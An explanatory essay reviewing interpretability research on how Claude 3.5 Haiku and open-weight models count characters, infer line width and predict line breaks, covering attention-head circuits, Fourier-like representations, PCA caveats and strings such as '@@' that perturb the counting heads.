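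Karkada and colleagues cite Haiku's line breaking as an example of the kind of curve they want to explain, but their proofs don't cover it because a character count isn't a word. Text doesn't label the character at which each token ends, so a table of words that occur together has no row for "42 characters", and the model has to compute the count. Adding ten characters to both the line width and the character count leaves the correct prediction unchanged, and this symmetry might play a similar role. But a theory of word embeddings can't establish whether training turns that symmetry into waves.

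An experiment by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, helps separate the two explanations. They trained small autoencoders to compress and then reconstruct lists of which common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. The months formed a circle in what the autoencoder learned, but they also formed one when the researchers ran PCA directly on the word lists, so the shape came from the data.

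The number of available dimensions also mattered. In an artificial version with twelve features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, arranged the features in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and gave each feature its own direction when it had twelve. So even when the circle comes from the statistics of the data, a model may use it only if it is short of dimensions. The capacity and statistics explanations are complementary in this respect.

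But Prieto and colleagues also found shapes that the statistics of the data can't explain. They trained a network to predict the direction from one of 1,000 US cities to another, showing it each pair only once so that no two cities tended to occur together. The network still learned a map, from which a linear probe could read the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy on the task fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the map, and to 22% when they removed those directions. They call such features "value-coding" because they represent a quantity the model needs for a calculation. They apply the same term to the circles in models trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

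Haiku's character count looks much more like the city map than like the months. Two counts never occur at the same token, so their arrangement can't reflect how often they occur together there, and the model needs the count for a comparison. The Wikipedia results therefore shouldn't be read as an explanation of the count curve, though they may explain why months and years make similar shapes.

### Would PCA show waves anyway?

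PCA can produce waves from data that contain no oscillation. Shinn demonstrates this in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which Dyer and Kording discuss in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023). Neuroscientists often record signals that are smooth and shifted in time relative to one another, and PCA turns such signals into oscillating components. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can yield similar components, which makes the components weak evidence of where the data came from.

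A neuroscience paper, *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, gives a simple example of how this happens. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron *i* has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t).$$

PCA finds one component for the bump and another for its slope, $z'(t)$, which rises above zero and then falls below it. Larger shifts of the bump add further components with more swings, so a single bump looks like several oscillating signals in the plot.

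Statisticians call a related effect the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes in 2005. They used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points to match a table of distances. Each party formed a horseshoe. In their model of the votes, the politicians differ only in their position on a straight line from left to right. The method preserves their order but bends the line into a horseshoe, because it uses a measure of distance that is accurate only for politicians who are close together. With exact distances, it would recover the straight line.

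In physics, *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) also links waves, in the form of Fourier modes, to the principal components of systems that look the same at every point of a grid.

None of these papers is about character counts, so applying them to Haiku is an inference, though it seems a fair one for some of the evidence. When 150 points each take a random step from the last in a space with very many dimensions, their principal components are waves, and the *k*-th component explains a share of the variance proportional to $1/k^2$. The top six components of such a random path therefore explain about 91% of the variance, compared with 95% for Haiku's count curve. This makes the 95% figure, the helical look of the plots and the close Fourier fit weak evidence for a special structure. The curve's resemblance to the curves for colours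 and years is also weak evidence that the same process made them all.

Despite the objection, PCA can't have bent a straight line into Haiku's curve. It only rotates the data and drops some directions, so if the mean vectors lay on a line, one component would explain all their variance. Gurnee and colleagues applied PCA to the mean vectors themselves, without changing the distances in the way that bent the politicians' line into a horseshoe.

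The ringing is also harder to attribute to PCA, because it appears in the responses of probes trained directly on the residual stream. In the random walk, the covariance between two points keeps falling with distance unless PCA discards the smaller components. The rebound in the probes suggests that the model itself has packed the counts into few dimensions.

The evidence for how attention heads shift the curve comes from the model's weights, and the evidence that Haiku uses the count subspace comes from the ablation and patching experiments. But neither experiment flattened the ripples while keeping the counts in order, so the claim that the ripples themselves make Haiku's counting more precise still rests mainly on the capacity argument and on how the rings grow as the estimate sharpens.

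## How the count is built from token lengths

Haiku has a rough character count by the end of layer 0, its first layer. The attention heads in that layer receive only token embeddings. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears, so it can hold the length of that token but not the length of the line so far. The heads therefore have to combine the lengths of the tokens in the line to produce the count.

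### Token lengths in the embeddings

Training can store any information that helps prediction in a token's embedding, including the token's length. *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (2024) trained a small network to predict the number of characters in a token from its embedding; for example, it should predict four from the embedding of "word". A regression like this can show whether the length is recoverable, but not how the model arranges different lengths.

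Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's embeddings over all tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, and ran PCA on the averages. The first three components explain 70% of the variance. The lengths form a rough circle in the first two components and oscillate in the third, much like the ripples in the count curve. The shape alone is weak evidence of anything special, since the first three components of a 14-point random walk would explain about 84% of the variance.

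The researchers also found features in layer 0 that respond to short, medium and long tokens. The features' ranges overlap, so some tokens activate both the medium and the long feature. Some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that these tokens have features of their own, which have partly absorbed the information about length.

*How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be common function words, while long words are more often rare content words. The average embedding of three-character tokens therefore reflects how common words such as "the" and "and" are, as well as their length, so the circle may partly reflect word frequency. A head that relied on frequency would still estimate length fairly well, but it would misjudge the length of short, rare tokens.

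### How one head could count

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so it computes a weighted average of token lengths and can't add them up. If a head attended equally to every token on the line, it would output the average token length, which is the same for five four-character tokens as for twenty such tokens.

The previous newline offers a way round this. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy model in which a single head counts characters as follows:

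1. At the start of a line, the head puts all its attention on the previous newline. Researchers call a token that takes up spare attention in this way an attention sink.
2. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention. After *j* tokens, the newline has $1-\alpha j$ left.
3. The head writes nothing for the newline. For every other token, it writes a vector in one fixed direction *u*, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token.

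If token *i* has $\ell_i$ characters, the head's output is

$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\, \ell_i\, u = \alpha\, c\, u,$$

where *c* is the character count. The newline has turned the average into a sum. As the count rises, the output moves outwards along a straight ray.

Suppose the tokens in the last line of the aluminum prompt are its seven words, each with the space before it, and the comma. Their lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7, which add up to 42. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the newline gets 60% of the attention and the output has length 0.05 × 42 = 2.1. Eight one-character tokens would leave the same attention on the newline, but the output would have length 0.4.

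This head runs out of attention after $1/\alpha$ tokens, which here is 20 tokens, or about 90 characters of ordinary text, but Haiku can handle lines of 150 characters. A smaller $\alpha$ would extend the range but would also bring neighbouring counts closer together. The researchers suggest that a model could use several heads that start counting at different distances from the newline. They also note that a head could give tokens attention in proportion to their length.

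Softmax also makes it hard to give each token a fixed share of attention. Suppose the newline's score gives it *B* times the weight of any other token. After *j* tokens, each token's share is $1/(B+j)$, which shrinks as the line gets longer, and the output has length $c/(B+j)$. With *B* = 20 and tokens of equal length, 40 tokens produce an output only a third longer than 20 tokens do. The output still rises with the count, but counts late in the line become hard to tell apart.

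### What the heads in layer 0 do

Haiku's heads also use the previous newline as a sink. They estimate how many tokens are on the line and multiply by a typical token length, rather than adding up the lengths as the toy head does. They then adjust the result for the lengths of the tokens they attend to.

Gurnee and colleagues focused on five important attention heads in layer 0. They left out the MLPs because attention heads affect the count representation four times as much as MLPs do. The description below is therefore incomplete. If the two effects add up, the heads account for about four fifths of the total.

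The QK circuit estimates the number of tokens in the line. For the first *s* tokens of a line, each head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over up to *r* recent tokens. According to the researchers, once the newline gets no attention, the line must be at least *s* + *r* tokens long. The values of *s* and *r* differ from head to head.

The OV circuit converts this into a character count, using about 4 characters per token, the median token length. When all the attention is on the newline, the head writes an estimate of 4*s* characters. When none of it is, the estimate is 4(*s* + *r*) characters. The head raises this second estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter.

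Between these extremes the head blends the two estimates. It needs no extra machinery for this, because its output is already a sum weighted by attention. If the newline gets a share *a* of the attention, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat{c} = 4s\,a + 4(s+r)(1-a) + \text{correction for token length}.$$

#### Head L0H1

One example is L0H1, head 1 in layer 0, which attends to the newline for about the first 4 tokens and then spreads its attention over roughly the previous 4 to 8 tokens. With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, the rule gives 16 characters when all the attention is on the newline, 32 when the attention is evenly split, and 48 when the newline is too far back to attend to.

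To find out what the head writes, the researchers took the average embedding $E_t$ for tokens of length *t*, passed it through the head's OV matrix, and compared the result with the probe $P_c$ for each character count:

$$P_c^{\top} W_{OV} E_t .$$

A large positive value means that attending to a token of length *t* pushes the estimate towards *c*. They did the same with the newline's embedding. For L0H1 the results were as follows:

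| Where the head attends | Estimate from the rule | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline only | 16 | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Recent tokens, of average length | 48 | About 40 | – |
| Recent tokens, under 4 characters | Below 48 | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Recent tokens, 5 characters or more | Above 48 | Above 40 | 10–35 |

The first row makes sense because if a head still attends only to the newline, the current token must be near the start of the line. The researchers estimate that it is at most three tokens in, which is usually about 15 characters and rarely more than 30.

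The second row shows that the rule is only approximate. The rule gives 48 because it counts the 4 sink tokens plus the 8 in the spread, at 4 characters each. The researchers' walkthrough gives 40, based on about 8 tokens of about 5 characters each. The difference matters little for understanding the mechanism, but it would be a mistake to treat *s* and *r* as exact settings inside the model.

In all four plotted heads, the correction changes sign at a token length of about 4. Most of the heads also attend more to longer tokens, which weakly matches the toy model, where attention could be proportional to length.

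L0H1 can correct only for tokens within reach, so if a line opens with several long words and continues with short ones, the head will eventually lower its estimate even though the long words still take up space. Its estimate also stops rising once the newline is out of reach, so thirty tokens into a line it would still be 40 or 50 characters.

### Why it takes several heads

A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so Haiku needs other heads whose estimates keep changing after L0H1's has levelled off. The important heads in layer 0 have different offsets, and each is most informative over a different part of the line. Together they cover the whole line.

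The shape of the count curve also requires several heads. Suppose that, averaged over many texts, the tokens a head attends to have the same mix of lengths at every character count. Write *n* for the vector it writes for a newline, *t* for the average vector it writes for other tokens, and *a*(*c*) for the newline's average share of attention at count *c*. The head's average output is then

$$o(c) = a(c)\,n + (1-a(c))\,t = t + a(c)(n-t).$$

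As the line gets longer, *a*(*c*) falls from 1 to 0 and the output moves along a straight line from *n* to *t*. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues found: when they projected each head's output into the top three principal components of the count probes, each head in layer 0 seemed to write along a single ray.

A single attention head can't trace the count curve, because the head's output lies along a straight line and the curve bends. The point halfway between the vectors for 16 and 48 characters is not the vector for 32, just as the midpoint of a straight tunnel between two cities is not on the Earth's surface.

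Each head's output moves only along a line, but the sum of several heads' outputs can bend if their attention shifts away from the newline over different ranges of the count. For example, if one head's attention shifts between counts of 15 and 50 and another's between 40 and 90, their combined output moves in the first head's direction up to 40, turns between 40 and 50 while both are changing, and then moves in the second head's direction. With more heads and gradual shifts in attention, the bends become a smooth curve.

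This bend comes from the QK circuits, because the heads move their attention off the newline at different points. The OV circuit is a linear map, so it couldn't produce the bend by itself. More generally, Gurnee and colleagues note that a head's output is a linear combination of its inputs, so the curvature of those inputs limits how much the output can curve. Without help from the MLPs, a strongly curved representation needs several heads. The heads that compare the count with the line width divide the work in a similar way.

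To measure how well the five heads count, the researchers added up the heads' outputs and took the count whose probe responded most strongly. These predictions had an R² of 0.93. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, that means a typical error of about 11 characters, or two to three tokens. This is respectable after one layer, but far too rough for deciding whether "aluminum" fits on the line.

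### How layer 1 sharpens the estimate

The heads in layer 1 do much the same thing with better inputs. In layer 0, a token's position holds information only about that token, but by layer 1 it also holds a rough count of the characters in the line up to that point. A head that attends to an earlier token can therefore retrieve both that token's length and an estimate of the total length of everything before it.

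Gurnee and colleagues checked this in the weights by passing the layer 0 count probes through the OV matrices of layer 1 heads and comparing the results with the layer 1 probes. The heads respond to the earlier estimate of the count as well as to token length. Their outputs are curved, unlike the rays in layer 0, because their inputs are already curved. The sum of these outputs is a more complex curve that separates nearby counts better.

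Using eleven heads from the two layers raises R² from 0.93 to 0.97 and reduces the typical error from about 11 characters to between 7 and 8. These R² values don't show that later layers would lose the count without these heads. The weights provide stronger evidence of how each head works, and this evidence agrees with the attention patterns, but averaging by token length may obscure other properties that the heads respond to. Building the count within two layers may also be specific to Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested seven open-weight models layer by layer, and the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers.

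### Why counting letters is different

A model that tracks the length of a line can still fail to count the letter "i" in "distribution". In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers were balanced between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models' accuracy was close to that. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger models and instruction-tuned versions did not do much better.

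In T-Tech's study, one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, correctly predicts most of the newlines in wrapped text. A model can therefore do well at one of the two skills but not the other.

The models seem to have at least some of the information. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at a word's last token to predict how many times a letter occurs in the word. The probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words where the model went on to give the wrong answer. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

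The 80% figure calls for caution. Words with three *i*'s tend to be longer than words with none, so a probe could beat chance from length alone. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* avoids a similar problem by matching the lengths of tokens that do and don't contain a given letter. Datta and colleagues kept the words in their training and test sets separate, which prevents memorization but doesn't remove the length clue. The average also covers every letter, and for a rare letter the probe may only have had to distinguish zero occurrences from one.

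Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through the model into token probabilities, as if no layers remained. In the same Qwen model, three late components widened the gap between the model's answer and the correct one by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. In a Llama model of similar size, nearly all the effect came from the final MLP, which widened the gap by about 7.5 points. However, these measurements used only prompts that the models got wrong. The wrong answer had to be ahead by the end, so this selection would produce some widening anyway. Patching gives the claim some separate support. When the researchers restored one attention head's activations in Qwen's final layer from a prompt with the right word and letter, the answer got worse.

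Several differences between the tasks could explain why models handle line breaking better than counting the letters in a word. One is that a model can often break a line correctly even if its count is a few characters out, because many words either fit easily or are far too long, while an answer of 2 is wrong if the word has three *i*'s.

The tasks also need different facts about a token. Line breaking needs only its length, which Haiku's heads can extract with a linear map from the embedding. Letters seem harder to extract. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier couldn't recover a token's characters from its embedding, so the researchers had to use a nonlinear network. This is compatible with the results from Datta and colleagues' linear probes, which read activations from inside the model and predicted how often a letter occurred, not which letter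 came at each place. If Haiku's embeddings are similar, a head in layer 0 couldn't count letters the way it counts characters.

The models Datta and colleagues studied also seem to have no equivalent of Haiku's counting heads. Patching individual heads revealed none that specialized in carrying letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, only small effects scattered across many layers.

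Training may be the underlying reason. Every wrapped document trains a model to break lines, with a newline to predict every dozen or so tokens, whereas text that states how many times a letter occurs in a word is presumably much rarer. Gurnee and colleagues chose line breaking partly because they expect models to have clearer mechanisms for tasks common in their training data. Datta and colleagues also required an answer in a single token, so their results don't show how well the same models would count if they could spell the word out first.

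## How the line width is measured, and which strings disturb it

The character count is useful only together with the line width. Haiku has to infer the width from finished lines, which give lower and upper bounds on it.

### What finished lines reveal

Suppose a finished line has $\ell$ characters and the first word of the next line has $w$. With that word and the space before it, the line would have had $\ell + 1 + w$ characters, which was more than the line width *k*. Therefore

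$$\ell \le k \le \ell + w .$$

The longer the word after the break, the wider the range of possible line widths. The table shows this for the opening of the Gettysburg Address, which Gurnee and colleagues wrapped at 40 characters.

| Finished line | Length | Next word | Widths this line allows | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four score … our" | 34 | "fathers" | 34–41 | 34–41 |
| "fathers … continent," | 40 | "a" | 40–41 | 40–41 |
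| "a new … and" | 39 | "dedicated" | 39–48 | 40–41 |
| "dedicated … all" | 37 | "men" | 37–40 | 40 |

After four lines, 40 is the only width left. Taking the longest line so far as the width would have given the right answer after two lines, without any upper bounds, but only because the second line happens to fill all 40 characters. In other passages, a full line might not appear until much later.

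Upper bounds on the line width are awkward for a language model to use because they depend on the first word of the next line. Each token position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so that word isn't available when the model processes the newline. The model can store the line's length there, but it has to work out the upper bound at a later token or rely on its prediction of the next word.

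### Where Haiku stores the lengths

Haiku stores the length of a finished line at the newline that ends it. Gurnee and colleagues found features there that respond to the number of characters between that newline and the previous one. Like the character count features, each is active over a limited range, and together the ranges cover the possible widths. One of these is the feature for lines of 40 to 60 characters in the aluminum prompt, where the previous line has 47.

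*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also stores the length of a string of random characters at the closing delimiter, so this may be a common solution.

The features at Haiku's newlines could be tracking either the length of the line that has just ended or the line-width limit for the whole document. These are hard to tell apart in the rewrapped prose, because most lines stop only a few characters short of the limit.

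Haiku seems to measure finished lines much as it measures the current line, by adding together rough estimates from several attention heads. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the two sets of heads only partly overlap. They think this is because the counting heads use the previous newline as an attention sink. When the current token is a newline, a head that attended to the nearest newline would attend to the current token and measure an empty line. To measure the line that has just ended, a head has to attend to the newline before the current one.

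### How several lines combine into one width

Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines. They suggest it might take the maximum over all lines in the document, or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. They also did not study how the model adapts when the width changes partway through a document.

The choice matters even in the Gettysburg passage. After two lines, the longest is 40 characters and the plain average is 37. The third line reaches 35 characters at "Liberty,". Adding the next word, "and", would bring it to 39. A model that used the maximum would correctly add the word, while one that used the average would break the line too early. The average is nearly always too low, because wrapped lines can fall short of the limit but can't exceed it. A model could correct for this by adding a few characters to the average,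 since the typical shortfall is fairly predictable.

If a document wrapped at 60 characters contains a 90-character web address that can't be split, the maximum line length stays at 90 for the rest of the document, whereas a moving average recovers after a few lines.

An attention head could do either, or something in between. Suppose a head attends to all the earlier newlines, and its attention score rises by $\beta$ for each character in the line that a newline ended. After the softmax, the head's weighted average of the line lengths is

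$$\hat{k} = \frac{\sum_n e^{\beta \ell_n}\, \ell_n}{\sum_n e^{\beta \ell_n}} .$$

If $\beta$ is zero, this is the plain average, which is 37.5 for the four finished lines above. With $\beta$ = 0.5 it is 39.2, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum of 40. Nobody has shown that Haiku has a head like this. Such a head would average vectors on a curve instead of numbers, but the average of nearby points on a curve lies close to the curve, so the arithmetic is a reasonable guide when the lines have similar lengths.

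Haiku might also store each line's length at its newline, without combining these lengths into a single width. The heads that detect the end of the current line could then compare the count with the lengths stored at several newlines separately.

Haiku seems to do more than store each line's length in isolation. Gurnee and colleagues found another family of features that respond to how far short of the width a line ended. These features help predict the word after the break more than the break itself. When a line stops six characters short, the next word must have at least six characters, or it would have fitted. "Fathers", which follows the first line of the Gettysburg passage, has seven. A line's length alone doesn't show that it ended early, so the model must be comparing it with something else, presumably the lengths of earlier lines.

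Gurnee and colleagues suggest two rules the model could use to estimate line width from previous lines: taking their maximum length or a moving average. Researchers could test which it uses by giving it one line of 40 characters and one of 60, in both orders, and seeing where it breaks the next line. The order would affect a moving average but not a maximum.

#### How much earlier text a model needs

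Haiku predicts newlines well after only two finished lines, but Llama-3.1-8B does much worse with little context. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* tested Llama on documents wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters. The model's line breaks missed the target width by 13.5 characters on average, and by 32.9 when it had only one to three earlier lines. The errors were also larger at greater widths.

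Llama's estimates improve with more lines, which is good evidence that it infers the width from the text. But the bounds don't explain why its early estimates are so inaccurate, because even one finished line narrows the width to a range about as wide as the next word is long. After further training on wrapped text, Llama's error with one to three lines fell to 6.8 characters, so those lines contain enough information for much better estimates. Part of the original error may arise because one or two newlines don't prove that a text has a fixed width. After a line of 250 characters, a newline looks more like the end of a paragraph.

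T-Tech wrapped all its test documents at 150 characters, so its results for other open-weight models can't show whether those models adjust to different widths.

### A string that disturbs the measurement

If Haiku measures a line by attending from one newline to the previous one, a string that draws this attention elsewhere should disrupt its line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a string by examining the important counting heads on a wider range of text. They found that heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead.

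This string appears in git diffs, which are listings of the changes between two versions of a file. Each block of changes starts with a header that gives line numbers between two pairs of @ signs, and sometimes a line of code after them. The researchers' example is:

```
@@-14,30 +31,24 @@ export interface ClaudeCodeIAppTheme {
```

The header is 57 characters long, but the code takes up only the last 38. To find the length of the code, a model would need to start counting after the second "@@", so the heads' behaviour makes sense in a git diff.

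The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, without changing the line length. The heads that had attended from newline to newline now also attended to the "@@", and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

It isn't obvious why this should make a newline less likely. If the model measured an earlier line from the "@@" onwards, it would underestimate the width, and the current line should seem fuller than it is. Perhaps the heads that detect the end of a line respond when the count is slightly below the width. If the model measured the 47-character line as 30 characters, a count of 42 would be well past the limit, and those heads might not respond at all.

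#### Testing 180 other strings

To test whether any odd pair of characters in the middle of a sentence makes a model less sure of what comes next, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same two positions. Half of the strings repeated a single character. Most strings had a moderate effect on the probability of a newline, which usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were not clearly more disruptive than mixed ones.

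A few strings had a much larger effect, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. They included "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|" and a pair of backticks. The disruption correlated with how much a string drew the counting heads' attention away from its usual targets.

The correlation fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the diverted attention caused the change. A string that looks like code may also lead the model to predict code, where lines end for reasons other than width, and this could itself lower the probability of a newline. A more direct test would keep "@@" in the prompt but force the heads to use the attention pattern they had without it. If the newline prediction recovered, the diverted attention would be the cause.

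Some independent evidence suggests that separators can redirect attention. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find a key in a list of examples. The model's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on which character separated the examples, and its attention to the correct key was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. That task doesn't involve measuring lines, though, and the link between attention and accuracy is again a correlation.

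Even so, the "@@" result is more convincing than an explanation fitted to behaviour the researchers had already seen. They chose the string because of what the heads did in other text, and their prediction could have failed, for instance if other heads had compensated. But the experiment tests only where the heads attend. A model that stored line lengths along a straight line could be disrupted in the same way, so the result is not evidence that the model stores them along a curve.

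#### Asking which line is shorter

In the aluminum prompt, the model compares lengths only as a step towards predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also asked Haiku directly, in a multiple-choice question, which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" changed its answer too, regardless of the order of the choices.

When the text after the "@@" was longer than the whole of the other line, Haiku chose the other line as the shorter one, as it should if it starts counting at the "@@". Suppose one line has 50 characters, 30 of them after the "@@". Haiku should wrongly judge it shorter than a line of 40 characters, but not shorter than a line of 25. This result is the most informative because a general loss of confidence caused by strange punctuation wouldn't produce this pattern. However, it doesn't identify which heads are responsible, and a direct question may involve some that ordinary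 line breaking doesn't.

The researchers call these effects "visual illusions" and compare them with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks. They are "not claiming any direct analogy" with human vision, but they see a similarity in how a normally informative cue can mislead in the wrong setting. Depth cues help people judge the size of distant objects but can distort their judgement of a flat drawing. Similarly, "@@" shows where to start counting in a git diff, and it can mislead the model when it appears in a sentence about aluminum.

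## How attention compares the count with the line width

Haiku represents the character count at the current token and the lengths of finished lines at earlier newlines. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads use these to calculate how much room is left on the current line. They named these heads boundary heads because they attend to the previous newline when the character count gets close to the line width. The amount of attention depends on how many characters remain, so the heads' output carries an estimate of that number.

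An attention head cannot directly subtract the count from the line width, so it has to compare them through the inner product in its QK circuit.

### Why a single number isn't enough

If the query held only the count *c* and the key held only the width *k*, their inner product would be *ck*. In the aluminum prompt, that is 42 × 50 = 2,100. At the same count in a document 100 characters wide, the score would be 4,200, although 58 characters would remain instead of 8. At any width, the score rises with the count and has no peak where the two numbers match. Rescaling the numbers doesn't help, because it multiplies every score by the same constant.

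Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a one-dimensional code gives the model no natural threshold. That is true of the bare product, but a model could get round it by adding a constant coordinate to each vector:

$$(c,\ 1)\cdot(1,\ -k) = c - k .$$

This score equals minus the number of characters remaining, whatever the line width. It still has no peak, but a head could use it to detect the end of a line. If some other token had a fixed score of −10, the newline would get more attention than that token whenever fewer than ten characters remained.

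The better argument against a straight line is therefore that it can't keep 150 counts distinguishable without using vectors of very different lengths. A curve solves that problem, but it has no single coordinate for the attention head to subtract, so the head needs another way to compare the count with the line width.

### Turning one circle to match another

The simplest curve is a circle. Put the count at the angle $2\pi c/T$ and the width at the angle $2\pi k/T$, where *T* is the number of characters in a full turn:

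$$x_c = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi c}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi c}{T}\right), \qquad y_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{T}\right).$$

The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals $\cos(2\pi(c-k)/T)$. Unlike the product of two numbers, this has a peak, but the peak comes when the line is already full. The model needs a signal before then to decide whether a word fits.

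The QK circuit can provide it by turning the count through an extra angle of $2\pi e/T$. Writing $R_e$ for this rotation, the score becomes

$$(R_e x_c)^{\top} y_k = \cos\frac{2\pi(c+e-k)}{T},$$

which is highest when $k-c=e$. A head with an offset *e* of 8 responds most strongly when 8 characters remain. It matches a count of 42 with a width of 50, and a count of 92 with a width of 100. One set of weights therefore works for every line width.

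A rotation is a linear map, so $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can apply it. Either matrix works because the attention score depends only on the angle between the resulting query and key. $T$ must be at least as large as the range of distances, or the head would also respond when $e+T$ characters remained.

Designers build the same algebra into many language models through rotary position embeddings. *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* explains that these rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their token positions, so position affects the score only through the distance between two tokens. Boundary heads measure distance in characters instead, and they learn their rotation from text.

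#### Using several frequencies

A single circle gives a very broad peak. Adding faster waves makes the peak narrower, and the count curve already contains them.

Each frequency has its own pair of coordinates, and the head has to turn each pair in proportion to its frequency. To slide the curve along by *e* characters, it turns the pair for frequency *m* through $2\pi m e/T$. The score is then

$$\sum_m \lambda_m \cos\frac{2\pi m(c+e-k)}{T},$$

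where $\lambda_m$ is the weight of each frequency. All the cosines reach their peak together at $k-c=e$. If the head turned every pair through the same angle instead, the peaks would come apart. With an angle that shifts the slowest wave by 9 characters, the wave of frequency 3 would shift by only 3.

This sum is the similarity function from the Fourier derivation of ringing, shifted by *e* characters, so it has the same narrow peak and ripples.

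### Which curves can slide along themselves

The rotation works because one linear map moves every point on the Fourier curve to the next point. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a permutation argument, which begins in all 150 dimensions:

1. Take the circulant matrix *X* of ideal similarities and find its square root, the symmetric matrix that gives *X* when multiplied by itself. Column *i* of the square root is the vector $v_i$ for count *i*, and the inner products of these columns reproduce *X*.
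2. Let $\rho$ be the map that moves every coordinate one place along and puts the last one first. The square root is also circulant, so each column is the previous column moved one place along. Therefore $\rho$ sends $v_i$ to $v_{i+1}$.
3. Moving the rows and columns of *X* one place along together leaves *X* unchanged. It follows that $\rho$ never mixes eigenvectors that have different eigenvalues.
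4. Compressing the vectors to the top few eigenvectors therefore doesn't interfere with $\rho$. Shifting and then compressing gives the same result as compressing and then shifting, so a linear map in the small space still sends each count to the next.

Applying the map *e* times shifts the whole curve by *e* characters. The compression must keep or drop each cosine and sine pair as a whole, because shifting a cosine wave produces a mixture of cosine and sine. Gurnee and colleagues' five-dimensional example meets this condition because it keeps the constant and two complete pairs.

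Most bent curves have no such map. In six dimensions, a linear map is completely determined by where it sends six independent vectors. If it sends counts 1 to 6 to counts 2 to 7, that determines where it sends the other 144. On an arbitrary curve, it will send count 7 somewhere other than count 8. This is why a linear map generally couldn't slide the simulated points on a sphere along their own curve, even though those points rippled like Haiku's counts.

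The requirement is strong enough to say a good deal about the curve. If a map *M* takes each count to the next, then

$$x(c) = M^c\, x(0).$$

If the vectors must also stay similar in length however far the curve continues, the only solutions are circular waves and constants. A straight line with a constant coordinate also has a shift map, but its vectors keep getting longer. Requiring both a linear comparison and limited vector length therefore leads to Fourier features without relying on the capacity argument.

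Haiku's curve can only approximate this ideal. A rotation preserves distances, so it can shift every count along the curve by the same amount only if neighbouring counts are evenly spaced. Haiku's count features widen as the count rises, which suggests that neighbouring counts get closer together. The QK map also doesn't have to be a rotation, since training can make it stretch some directions and shrink others.

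In some open-weight models, the vector representing the count turns at a nearly steady rate as the count grows. T-Tech measured the angle of each count's mean vector in the plane of the first two principal components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle grew by about 1.9 degrees per character, and a straight-line fit had an R² of 0.983. The result for Qwen3-8B was almost the same. A rotation would need this steady rate, but PCA tends to produce waves from smooth sequences anyway, and T-Tech did not test whether any attention head rotates the curve.

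### The twist in Haiku's weights

To see what a real boundary head does, Gurnee and colleagues trained a set of probes for line width, like the 150 they had trained for character count. They used the attribution graph to find a head that activates features for an approaching line boundary. They then passed the count probes through the head's $W_Q$ and the width probes through its $W_K$, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair.

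| Where the probes are compared | Width that best matches count *i* | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | *i* | About 0.25 |
| After the boundary head's QK map | Slightly more than *i* | About 1 |
| After the QK map of a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

A cosine similarity of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the count and width curves lie in largely different directions in the residual stream. The circle derivation left out this difference by placing both curves on the same circle. The boundary head has to align the curves as well as offset them, which the researchers call "twisting" the count manifold. Afterward, the matching vectors point in almost exactly the same direction.

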